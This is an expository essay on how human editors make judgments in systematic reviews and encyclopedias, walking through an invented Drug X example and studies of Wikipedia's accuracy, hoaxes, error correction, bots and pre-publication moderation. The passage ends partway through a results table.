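# The role of human editorial judgment in AI-assisted synthesis of knowledge

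## What does an editor decide when knowledge is synthesised?

Knowledge synthesis means combining many sources into one account. Its most familiar product is the encyclopedia article. Doctors and policy makers rely more on the systematic review, a literature review whose authors find, select and combine studies using a method they fixed in advance. Editors have long used software for parts of this work. Reeves and Simperl recount in *Machines in the Margins* (2025) that the first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write and answer questions in ordinary language, can do much more of the work, including drafting whole articles, sorting search results and comparing claims with their sources.

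Editorial judgment is deciding what to cover, which sources to trust, how to weigh them, what the text may claim, and when to correct or withdraw it. Anyone who makes those decisions counts as an editor, including Wikipedia volunteers, review authors and paid journal staff.

Much of the work is mechanical, meaning that a right answer exists and somebody can look it up, such as the year of a trial or the number of patients in it. These tasks can still be slow, and people get them wrong. Other tasks call for judgment, because competent editors may read the same papers and still disagree. Some judgments are nevertheless poor, and colleagues can explain why, as when an editor trusts a manufacturer's brochure over a large trial.

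In an invented example, an encyclopedia article contains the sentence "Drug X reduces the risk of a migraine attack by a quarter." A footnote cites one randomised trial, which assigned patients at random to the drug or a dummy pill. All the patients were adults with frequent attacks. Within a month, 80 of the 100 patients on the dummy pill had an attack, compared with 60 of the 100 on Drug X.

### From the question to the correction

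Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care. Its training slides, *Selecting studies* (2022), divide a review into ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished text. Encyclopedia editors follow much the same steps, but less formally.

*Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) calls scope the "first and most important decision" in a review. Very little of this decision is mechanical, though an author can check a public register to see whether somebody else is already reviewing Drug X. Authors have to choose the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes. A review of Drug X in adults with frequent attacks is manageable but may turn up few trials. A review of every migraine drug in every kind of patient takes far more work and may be hard to read.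 Thomas and colleagues also warn that authors can pick a narrow scope to get the result they want. If Drug X works only in people with frequent attacks, a review that leaves out everyone else will make the drug look better than it is, as will a review that leaves out side effects.

The next step is the search. Running a query is mechanical, since anyone who enters the same words in the same database on the same day should get the same list. Choosing the words and the databases takes judgment, because a wide search finds more of the relevant studies but makes them harder to pick out from the irrelevant ones. Review authors mostly accept this. Arber, Wood and Miller, for example, describe the aim in *Search strategy development* as a search that is as extensive as possible. But Reeves and Simperl, in their review of software that writes Wikipedia content, searched mainly abstracts, because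 searching titles found very few papers and searching full texts found too many to handle.

Screening means deciding which of the studies found by a search belong in the review. Reeves and Simperl started with 4,909 records and kept 51. They removed 2,876 duplicates, which is mechanical work, and 1,593 records that didn't meet their criteria, which often takes judgment. For instance, they had to decide whether a tool that fills in a template from a user's answers generates content automatically. They decided that it doesn't, but that a tool that produces the template without the user does. They excluded another 361 papers because they dated from before 2014. Anyone can apply that rule by checking a date, but choosing the year took judgment, and Reeves and Simperl chose 2014 partly because many of the older methods looked outdated to them.

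Two numbers describe how well a person or a program screens. Sensitivity is the share of relevant items correctly kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant items correctly rejected. Suppose a search for trials of Drug X returns 1,000 records, 50 of them relevant, and a screener sorts them like this:

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 95 | 855 | 950 |

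Sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent, and specificity is 855 out of 950, also 90 per cent. The two kinds of error have different consequences. Somebody will discard the 95 irrelevant records after reading the full papers, but the five missed trials stay lost unless someone rechecks the rejected records. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so a program that rejected all 1,000 records would score 95 per cent despite missing all 50 relevant trials.

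Encyclopedia editors select mostly by deciding which sources to trust, and rarely screen a thousand records. Wikipedia's volunteer-written guideline on identifying reliable sources (medicine), in its October 2020 version, ranks reviews, expert bodies' guidelines and standard textbooks above papers in which researchers report their own experiments. This stricter standard applies only to medical claims. In the guideline's made-up example, an ordinary reliable source is enough for the year Dr Foster's pills went on sale, but the claim that they cure everything needs the strongest medical sourcing.

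Data extraction, copying the facts and figures a review needs from each included study, is probably the most mechanical step. For Drug X it means copying four numbers and dividing 60 per cent by 80 per cent to get 0.75, which means the risk fell by a quarter. Extraction requires judgment when papers are untidy. An abstract may give a different figure from the results table. Two articles may describe the same trial, and an author who misses this counts its patients twice. In *Collecting data*, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) want authors to state beforehand which part of a paper they will use if its figures conflict. They also require at least two people to extract outcome data separately, because peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice extraction errors.

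Next the editor weighs the evidence, beginning with each study on its own. The editor assesses its risk of bias, which means judging how far its design or reporting could have distorted its result. The paper ought to report whether the migraine patients knew which pill they were taking, but the editor has to judge how far that knowledge could have affected their headache diaries. In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues divide the work accordingly: assessors answer set questions, an algorithm proposes a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the assessors may overrule it if they give their reasons.

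Now suppose that two later trials found no benefit from Drug X. Once somebody has decided that the three trials are similar enough to average, calculating the average is arithmetic. Deciding how much confidence it deserves is harder. More than 100 organisations use the GRADE scheme, which rates certainty at four levels from high to very low. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons for lowering the rating: flaws in the studies, unexplained disagreement between them, patients or treatments that differ from those in the question, too few data, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. Careful editors could disagree about whether the difference between the Drug X results is unexplained. If the later trials enrolled people with only occasional attacks, one editor may accept that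 as the explanation and another may consider it a guess.

An editor has to match the wording of a finding to the certainty of the evidence. In a sample table from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea in children under five taking antibiotics, where certainty is moderate, and "may" decrease it in older children, where certainty is low. The editor also has to choose which numbers to report. Cutting a risk by a quarter lowers it by 20 percentage points if it starts at 80 per cent, but by only five if it starts at 20 per cent. This is why Schünemann and colleagues want readers to see the absolute figures beside the relative one. Someone at the lower risk who saw only the 20-point drop would expect four times the benefit they could hope for.

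Checking a summary's numbers against the paper and confirming that each effect points the same way in both are mechanical tasks, but deciding whether the summary is fair takes judgment. Editors can check text before readers see it (pre-publication review) or after (post-publication review). Journals rely mainly on the former, while Wikipedia, where most edits appear at once, relies mainly on the latter. Publishing takes a click, but somebody has to decide that the text is good enough.

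Correction starts from facts that anybody can look up, such as a retraction notice on the Drug X trial or the appearance of a new review, but how an editor should respond to them is less obvious. Wikipedia's guideline on identifying reliable sources (medicine) gives the example of vitamin E and prostate cancer. While the only evidence is one large trial, the editor attributes the result to that study and gives its date. Once reviews have confirmed the result, the editor can state as fact that vitamin E does not lower the risk. If no review appears in a reasonable time, the editor should remove the claim. The guideline doesn't set a number of months, so editors have to argue about what is reasonable.

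### Five questions about one sentence

A checker reading the Drug X sentence in the finished article can first ask whether its source exists. It does, and anyone can look it up. This check matters more with AI drafts because an LLM can hallucinate, or make up, a detail or source.

The editor decides whether the paper supports the sentence. If a real source does not contain the claim it is cited for, the citation fails verification. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires the source to support the claim explicitly and the editor who adds the claim to supply the citation. The Drug X paper does report a drop of a quarter, but only over one month and in adults with frequent attacks, so a strict checker would want the sentence to include those limits. The checker also needs the full paper, because an abstract leaves out background and sometimes misrepresents the conclusions.

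Editors have to use judgment even to decide whether a source is reliable. Most would accept a randomised trial in a peer-reviewed journal as respectable evidence, but many would not base an unqualified medical claim on that trial alone.

The sentence fails when an editor checks whether other studies disagree, because two later trials do. The cited paper predates those trials and could not reveal the problem, so a checker who only compares the sentence with its footnote will pass it every time.

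The editor still has to decide whether the sentence belongs in the article. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may agree to leave out verifiable material that does not improve the article. An article on Drug X should cover the trials, including the conflict. In a general article on migraine, a drug with so little evidence may not deserve mention alongside treatments supported by dozens of trials.

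The five questions rest on separate standards. A text is accurate if what it states is true. It is verifiable if a reader can find each claim in the source cited for it. It is balanced if it gives each finding and viewpoint the weight that the reliable sources, taken together, support. The Drug X sentence is verifiable but, as a general claim about migraine, probably inaccurate. Conversely, a researcher who has seen unpublished data may know something true that no reader can verify, and Wikipedia's verifiability policy excludes it however sure the researcher is. An article might also describe six favourable trials correctly, each with a sound footnote, and leave out the side effects. Each sentence would be accurate and verifiable, but the article would still mislead because balance depends on the whole text.

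Encyclopedias and systematic reviews also require different judgments. Researchers write systematic reviews to combine sources into a conclusion that none of them contains, which Wikipedia's editors may not do. When three trials of a drug conflict, the reviewer decides what they show together, while the encyclopedia editor decides which review to believe and how much of it to repeat.

### Four roles for a person

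A person can take part in synthesis as author, checker, arbiter of disputes or the one who answers for the result, and often holds several of these roles at once. The author drafts the text and makes the first choice of sources and wording. The checker compares the draft with the sources and corrects it, which is called human verification when an AI system produced the draft. The danger then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A checker who finds "a quarter" already filled in beside the Drug X trial may only glance at the paper before accepting the figure.

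In independent double review, two people do the same task without seeing each other's answer, then settle the differences. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires this for deciding which studies are eligible. Because neither person can rely on the other's answer, one person's mistake tends to show up as a disagreement.

When two reviewers still disagree after discussion, an arbiter has to decide. *Selection of studies*, guidance from JBI, a research organisation at the University of Adelaide, provides for a third reviewer in this role. Mechanical disputes seldom reach the arbiter because the answer is usually in the paper. The arbiter is needed for questions such as whether the later migraine trials studied the same kind of patient.

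The person who answers for the result may have done none of the drafting or checking. If the Drug X sentence misleads a patient, that person must explain it, correct it or take it down. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) assigns that duty to a review's authors, who remain accountable for its content, methods and findings and for the decision to use AI at all. The statement was written on behalf of Cochrane, JBI and two other bodies that publish reviews, all of which support the aims of a wider set of recommendations called RAISE. It says authors should declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". Its examples include eligibility, risk of bias, data extraction and the plain-language summary. Help with spelling and grammar generally needs no declaration. Including data extraction seems right, even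 though much of it is copying, because somebody has to choose which of a paper's figures to copy, and readers would want to know if software made the choice.

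## How well do encyclopedias find and correct errors?

An encyclopedia's accuracy depends on how many errors get in and how long they stay. Researchers had measured both long before LLMs began to write reference text. Most studied Wikipedia, because its public edit history shows who changed what and when.

### Two encyclopedias, 42 subjects

In December 2005 Jim Giles reported in the journal Nature that Wikipedia came close to the online Encyclopædia Britannica in the accuracy of its science entries. The journal's news team had sent each of 50 pairs of entries to an expert. Each pair had one entry from each encyclopedia on the same subject, and the expert wasn't told which was which. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The team got 42 usable reviews back and counted the errors the experts had found.

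In the articles that Nature compared, Wikipedia had 162 errors and Britannica had 123, or averages of 3.9 and 2.9 per article, according to The Signpost's *Nature study* (2005), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Only eight of the errors were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, and each encyclopedia had four of those. The worst article was on Dmitri Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

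Three months later Britannica demanded a full retraction. Its response, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), lists dozens of complaints, many about the text the experts received. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another reviewed an entry on the aldol reaction that the journal's staff had assembled from two articles. Britannica also objected that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer "corrected" Britannica's spelling of the Italian town Crotone, which was already right. Other supposed errors were editorial judgments. The reviewer of an 825-word article on the physicist Paul Dirac wanted it to cover more of his work, while Britannica's editors thought a general reader needed only the most significant parts.

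Nature stood by the story. It replied that its team had set out to compare what a visitor to each website would find, and had not counted missing details that nobody would expect in a summary. The journal conceded that the stitched entry might have confused its reviewer, but pointed out that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors and had since corrected many of them. One of Britannica's objections was that Mendeleev might have been either the 13th or the 14th child in his family, but its own article had said he was the 17th.

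The journal's main defence was that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their honest mistakes should have raised both counts equally. This answers the charge of bias well, but it gives less support to the claim that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Suppose the reviewers wrongly marked 60 statements in each encyclopedia. The true counts would then be 102 and 63, and Wikipedia would have 62 per cent more errors than Britannica, not the 32 per cent in the published counts. Hiding the names also can't correct for the use of excerpts, if Britannica's articles lost more in the cutting than Wikipedia's did.

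Reagle, in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, noticed that subjects with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other, with a correlation of 0.574, where 1 is a perfect match. Some subjects may be harder to write about, or some experts may be pickier. Because the same person read both entries, the error counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. An average such as "four errors per article" therefore depends partly on the reviewers, and the comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable than either average.

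The experts read each entry as it stood on one day, so they had no way to see how quickly editors could update Wikipedia. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told the journal that this speed was Wikipedia's greatest strength.

### Planting errors and waiting

The direct way to measure how quickly an encyclopedia corrects errors is to insert false claims and see how long they last. Alexander Halavais, a professor, did this to Wikipedia in 2004 with mundane, plausible claims, such as that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected them to stay up for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

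The philosopher P. D. Magnus suspected that such results depend on how the errors are inserted. An editor who catches one false claim can look up the same user's other changes and undo them all. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) therefore inserted false claims into articles about philosophers in November and December 2007, aiming to scatter them so that finding one would not lead an editor to the others. According to Anderson's (2008) summary in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, editors corrected between a third and a half of the claims within 48 hours, and the median response time was 2 hours 15 minutes.

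The log in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 false claims. Editors removed 15, flagged three as doubtful and left 18 alone. Fourteen of the 15 removals came within eight hours. Editors had not yet removed or flagged 21 of the claims by then, and they acted on only three of those over the next 40 hours.

It is hard to predict from the wording of a false claim whether it lasted. Editors removed the claim that Hegel ran naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer and the more believable claim that Alan Turing had gout, but they missed the claim that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. Which editors happened to be looking seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording. Despite the precautions, three users made nine of the 15 removals, each catching one claim and then others. A claim that David Hume had taken up wrestling survived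 the full 48 hours. Four hours later a vandal added sexually explicit nonsense to the same article, and the editor who removed it noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation.

Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test in 2015. Half of the errors he inserted into articles were still there after more than two months, according to IOL's *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*. One of them, on the prominent page about inflammation, was the claim that volcanic rock produced by the human body causes the pain. Kohs estimated that over 100,000 people had seen it.

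These experiments are too small and too different from each other to give a single rate of correction. The range of results suggests that "Wikipedia corrects itself within hours" is true of some errors and badly wrong about others. Better tools do not seem to have made much difference. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", but admitted that the method was crude.

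### Why a few hoaxes last for years

A much larger study, *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), collected 21,218 hoax articles that other people had written and that editors had found and deleted from the English Wikipedia. In each article, the writer had made up the whole subject, such as a person or a language. The study leaves out false statements in otherwise true articles because Wikipedia has no label that researchers could use to find them.

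Since November 2007, trusted editors have examined new articles in a process called patrol, reaching 80 per cent within an hour and 95 per cent within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted after patrol before somebody flagged it. Editors flagged 90 per cent within an hour, but only another 2 per cent over the rest of the first day. After a month they had flagged 96 per cent, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of lasting another year.

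This is probably partly because patrollers remove the crude hoaxes first, leaving the better ones. It is probably also because doubting an article is somebody's job only during patrol, and afterwards depends on whoever happens to come by. Magnus's planted claims followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The published survival times may be too short, because the data contain only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. When the researchers ran a detection program over Wikipedia's history, they found an article on "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been up for six years and 11 months.

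Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to be caught a little sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Long-lived hoaxes also collected far more views in total than short-lived ones, whereas the totals would be roughly equal if every reader had the same small chance of exposing a hoax. Most hoaxes had hardly any readers, with a median of three views a day among those that lasted at least a week. Yet 24 hoaxes passed 10,000 views without being exposed.

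Appearance matters more. The researchers compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month with five or more views a day, with equal numbers of three other kinds of article, including failed hoaxes that editors caught during patrol and genuine articles that somebody mistook for hoaxes.

| | Genuine, never flagged | Successful hoax | Failed hoax | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
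| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

Successful hoaxes are long and have about as many links as genuine articles, while failed hoaxes are mostly bare text. Genuine articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes look more like hoaxes than like other genuine articles on three measures of formatting, which suggests that editors rely on formatting to decide which articles to doubt. One carefully made hoax, about a "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. Formatting is even weaker evidence now that an LLM can produce it in seconds.

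Links into an article are harder to fake than links out of it. About 60 per cent of genuine subjects were mentioned elsewhere on Wikipedia before they had an article, compared with 40 per cent of successful hoaxes and 20 per cent of failed ones. Some hoaxers seem to have planted the mention themselves. For 24 per cent of successful hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article. The same was true of under 5 per cent of genuine articles.

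The researchers then tested how well ordinary people spot a hoax. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with 64 genuine articles of similar length and formatting, and asked paid online workers to pick the fake in each pair without searching the web. The workers were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links. About two thirds of their judgments were wrong for both "TV5", a fake Malaysian television channel, and DXMM, a real Philippine radio station with a short, clumsily written article.

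On the same pairs, a classifier, a program trained on known hoaxes and genuine articles, scored 86 per cent. The program could use the author's edit history and earlier mentions of the subject, whereas the workers could see only the page. When the researchers limited the program to the page's appearance, it scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing, as expected because they had matched the articles on appearance. The program's advantage came from information outside the article. A person who looked up the author's history and searched for the subject would presumably also do better than 66 per cent, though the experiment did not test that.

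### How an edit meets Wikipedia's defences

On most Wikipedia articles, these checks begin after readers can see the edit, although some encyclopedias require an editor's approval first. Suppose somebody with a new account replaces "a quarter" with an obscenity in the article on Drug X. Somebody else changes "a quarter" to "a half" and leaves the footnote unchanged.

A bot, a program that edits without a person's approval, checks both edits first. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, trace this kind of bot to 2006, when vandals were adding the name of the cartoon character Squidward to pages across Wikipedia. A volunteer wrote a program that looked for simple patterns of text and undid the damage. Its successor, ClueBot NG, learned to recognize vandalism from examples. By 2012 it was undoing, or reverting, more than 40,000 acts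 of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. It would almost certainly catch the obscenity. But Halfaker and colleagues note that such bots catch only the most egregious vandalism, so it may miss "a half", which is an ordinary phrase in an ordinary sentence.

The next check comes from patrollers, volunteers who review recent changes across the site. A program called Huggle puts suspicious edits in a queue and shows the old and new text side by side, and the patroller approves or rejects each one with a click. The Drug X edit might move up the queue because it came from a new account. A patroller could then open the trial and see that the risk fell by a quarter. But with hundreds of edits waiting, the patroller may instead revert the change on suspicion, or let it through because the sentence still has its footnote.

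Editors who care about migraine may have the article on their watchlist, which shows recent changes to the pages they follow. They see fewer edits than a patroller does and know the subject better, so they are the most likely to remember what the trial found. An obscure article may have no such editor, or only one who stopped editing years ago.

After that, the error stays until a reader doubts the number, checks it and edits the page, and most people who look up a migraine drug want only the answer.

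ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, which let researchers see how well people and other programs corrected errors without it. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found in *When the Levee Breaks* that the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled during the outages. People and other programs reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they reverted the remaining bad ones later. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters because more readers see an error every hour it remains, and because volunteers who are busy removing obscenities have less time for less obvious errors. The outages were too short to show whether volunteers would have kept up for a year. They also provide little evidence about subtle errors, which the bot missed even when it was working.

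### The cost of fast rejection

Wikipedia had built these tools to cope with its popularity. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker and colleagues argue that the tools contributed to the decline by driving away newcomers who would have become good editors.

The researchers used people's first editing sessions to identify "desirable" newcomers, those who were evidently trying to help. They counted a newcomer as having stayed if that person edited again between two and six months later. The proportion of desirable newcomers held steady, but other editors rejected more and more of their edits, and fewer of them stayed. Newcomers whose work was rejected were more likely to leave, especially when the rejection came through one of the semi-automatic tools. These tools also changed how new users were greeted. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users got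 their first message from a program, and that message was often a warning.

This evidence is observational, since nobody randomly assigned newcomers to a polite or a brusque reception. The researchers address the possibility that later newcomers were simply worse. They also doubt that editors left because the encyclopedia was finished, since only 0.362 per cent of its articles had a "good" rating. Article length is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Newcomers in 2009 were working on articles four times as long as those newcomers edited in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Some editors may therefore have left because mature articles are difficult to improve, whatever tools the patrollers used.

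The hoax study points to the same problem. Like failed hoaxes, genuine articles by beginners have few links, little formatting and a new account behind them, so any filter that relies on these signs will reject some honest people. Wikipedia's editors considered that loss acceptable when they had plenty of contributors. But patrollers and watchlist-keepers start out as newcomers, so a site that loses too many newcomers will later be short of people who catch what bots miss.

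### Errors with a respectable footnote

Most of this research concerns errors that a suspicious editor could spot without opening a source. The claims Magnus planted appear in the log without footnotes, and Kumar's hoaxes described things that didn't exist, although some linked to real websites for credibility. Nature's experts could have caught a false claim with a perfect citation, but the journal did not report which of the 285 errors had such citations or how long the errors had been there.

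When a journal retracts a paper, a Wikipedia sentence based on it still has a footnote to a real study, often in a well-known journal. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English Wikipedia. In 28.4 per cent of cases, the editor who added the citation mentioned the retraction in the text. Editors added another 51.5 per cent before the retraction. They added the remaining 20.1 per cent after the retraction without mentioning it, when a quick search might have prevented the mistake.

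Citations of retracted papers that needed repair went unrepaired for a median of 3.68 years, whereas vandalism typically lasts minutes or hours. Shi and colleagues counted a repair only if an editor removed the citation or put a warning in the text, so some readers who checked the reference list would have learned of the retraction sooner. A retracted paper can also contain true statements. Even so, these citations should be easy to repair, because someone else has already found the problem and published a notice, and a program called RetractionBot flags affected citations for editors. Editors tended to repair flagged citations faster, but they still had to decide what to do with the sentence that cited the paper.

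Editors took longer to correct citations to retracted papers that other scientists had cited often. The researchers suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative, though their data show only an association. If they are right, the signs of quality that help editors choose a source also make them slower to correct it after it is retracted. The delay also varied by field. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports a median of 228 days in the physical sciences and longer delays in other fields.

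A false claim can also gain a supporting citation after it is published. A prankster wrote on Wikipedia that a university friend, Alan MacMasters, had invented the toaster, and added a doctored photograph. The website Input uses the story to explain circular sourcing, in which a journalist copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and a later editor cites the journalist's article as proof of it. Checking the claim against its footnote won't reveal the error, because the two agree. The checker has to find out where the journalist got the information, and the journalist may not have named a source.

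Errors can persist in copies after the original is corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a web search for errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. At least 124 of 1,764 errors were still in circulation, though a further check reduced that count to about 116. Of the 124, 113 were on websites not run by the EU, where its editors cannot change the text.

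Comparing articles with each other can expose some errors that a footnote check would miss, because when two claims conflict, at least one must be wrong. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, reports an estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of the English Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in the encyclopedia. This method misses an error that appears only once or that every article repeats. If the Drug X article cites a sound trial but overstates its findings, no journal will retract the trial, and other articles may not contradict the claim. None of these studies measures how long that kind of error lasts.

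## Does an editorial hierarchy make an encyclopedia more accurate?

An encyclopedia has an editorial hierarchy when some people can approve, undo or block other people's work. The argument for a strict hierarchy is that it could catch the errors that otherwise last longest. For example, a busy patroller may let through an overstated claim about a drug, whereas a neurologist who had to approve the article would probably read the trial behind it. But the neurologist also has patients to see, so the article may wait months for approval.

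### Experts at the gate

Jimmy Wales founded Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia, in March 2000, with Larry Sanger as editor-in-chief. Volunteers who knew the subject wrote the articles, and every article had to pass seven stages before publication. The editors assigned the topic and found a lead reviewer, who assessed the draft. Other members then reviewed it, a lead copyeditor and further volunteers corrected the prose, and an editor gave final approval.

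Nupedia completed 21 articles in its first year. Wikipedia, which Wales and Sanger started in January 2001 partly to supply Nupedia with drafts, had about 18,000 after its first year. Nupedia closed in September 2003. Its articles may well have been better, but it would have had no article on what most people looked up.

Sanger tried a compromise with Citizendium, which opened to the public in March 2007. Contributors had to use their real names but could publish immediately. Experts guided the work and could approve a finished version of an article. This approval was supposed to set Citizendium apart from Wikipedia, but a decade after the site's launch, experts had approved only about 160 of its roughly 17,000 articles.

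The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has lasted much longer than Nupedia did. Since 1995 it has published signed entries by philosophers. Subject editors referee each entry and each substantial revision before publication, and authors agree to revise their entries every few years. It now has about 1,800 entries. Other expert encyclopedias are similar in size or smaller. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also founded in 1995, has about 900 entries, and Scholarpedia had 1,816 peer-reviewed articles in December 2022, almost 17 years after it opened. The Stanford encyclopedia probably succeeded where Nupedia failed because it stuck to one discipline, in which a signed and refereed entry helps an academic's career.

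Scheduled revision gives someone the job of rereading the whole entry, including claims no reader has questioned, and nobody at Wikipedia has that job. But a reader who spots a mistake in the Stanford encyclopedia can only report it, and its revision cycle of several years is not obviously faster than Wikipedia's slow repair of citations to retracted papers.

It is hard to say how much accuracy the experts added. The Stanford encyclopedia has an excellent reputation among philosophers, but philosophers also write it, and a blind comparison like Nature's would need to recruit its judges from among them.

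### Who can overrule whom on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, even without an account. Administrators, who are volunteers chosen by other editors, can delete pages, block users, and limit who may edit a page. Bureaucrats can add or remove administrators. Checkusers can see an account's technical data, including its internet address, which helps them catch one person posing as several. Stewards, whom volunteers elect, hold such powers across all language editions.

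Administrators are supposed to use these powers in public and at other people's request. *There Is No Cabal* (2007), a study of Wikipedia's rules and customs, describes separate request pages for promoting or banning a user and for protecting or deleting an article. An administrator can delete an article immediately if it plainly breaks the rules. Less obvious cases go through either a proposal that anyone can contest or a full debate, and editors can appeal the result to a review board.

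Editors who disagree about a sentence argue on the article's talk page and may invite outsiders to comment. The English Wikipedia also has an elected Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' conduct and generally leaves the content to them. Nobody in this hierarchy has the job of deciding whether Drug X works. An administrator's opinion on migraine officially counts for no more than anyone else's, but an administrator can in effect settle an argument by blocking the editors on the other side.

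Wikipedia gives credentials no formal weight either, and it usually cannot check them. From 2005 to 2007 an editor called Essjay posed as a professor of religion, used the false credential to gain an advantage in some discussions, and became an administrator and an arbitrator.

### More editors, or different ones

A hierarchy might make an encyclopedia more accurate by helping its editors coordinate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (Kittur and Kraut, 2008) found that adding editors improved an article only when they coordinated well, and otherwise made it worse. Editors could plan the article on its talk page, or a few of them could do most of the writing and set a structure for others to fill in. When there were many editors, concentrating the writing in a few of them helped, but more discussion did not. Both methods helped more while the article was still taking shape. The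 few who did most of the writing led through their work on the article and needed no official rank.

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, also found that among articles of the same length with the same number of edits, those with more editors tended to have lower quality ratings. They mainly studied the editors' politics, using about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 to +1 according to how much text that person had added to articles about American liberalism or American conservatism. An article's polarisation was the variance of its editors' scores, which is high when strong liberals and strong conservatives both work on it.

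More polarised groups of editors produced better-rated articles in all three subjects. One extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 18.6 for political articles and by about two for articles on social issues and science. But one unit is the whole distance between a group with identical scores and a group split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase in polarisation of that size would raise the odds by about 12 per cent in politics and 3 per cent in the other subjects.

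The measurements are also rough. People sometimes write about a movement because they oppose it, and when the researchers checked their scores against the party preferences of 28 American editors, the correlation was just 0.35. The quality ratings came from a program that matched human editors' ratings 63 per cent of the time. It measured features of the text, so a long, tidy article with a false claim in it could score well. No one assigned editors to articles at random either, so people who are willing to work with political opponents may simply be better editors.

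The talk pages suggest how disagreement could help. Polarised groups argued more but less abusively, stuck to fewer topics, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, especially those on neutrality and original research. One editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality and admitted that the article was better for it. Disputes were more bitter, and often ended in bans, when a lone editor tried to correct the slant of a like-minded group.

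### Holding edits back

In 2008, German Wikipedia became the first to use FlaggedRevs, software that holds back edits by people the community doesn't yet trust. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when 17 language editions, including German, Russian, Esperanto and Bengali, turned it on.

Suppose a reader without an account changes "a quarter" to "a half" in German Wikipedia's article on Drug X. The edit joins a queue, and other readers continue to see the last approved version. A volunteer with review rights can approve the change, amend it and publish it, or restore the old text. The same change by a trusted editor would appear at once. Only registered users can earn this status, which German Wikipedia grants automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

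Tran and colleagues counted edits for the 12 months before and after each edition switched on FlaggedRevs. They fitted a trend to each edition's earlier months, then tested whether the level jumped or the trend changed afterwards. They had no comparison group of editions without FlaggedRevs, so another change in the same month could have produced a false effect. But the editions adopted the system at different times, so unrelated changes are unlikely to have coincided with adoption in all 17.

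The researchers treated an edit as low quality if another editor reverted it. Because Wikipedia editions differ greatly in size (German is much larger than Interlingua, for example), they expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly figure normally varied.

| Immediate change, in standard deviations | No account | First-time registered | Returning registered | Everyone |
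|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Total number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

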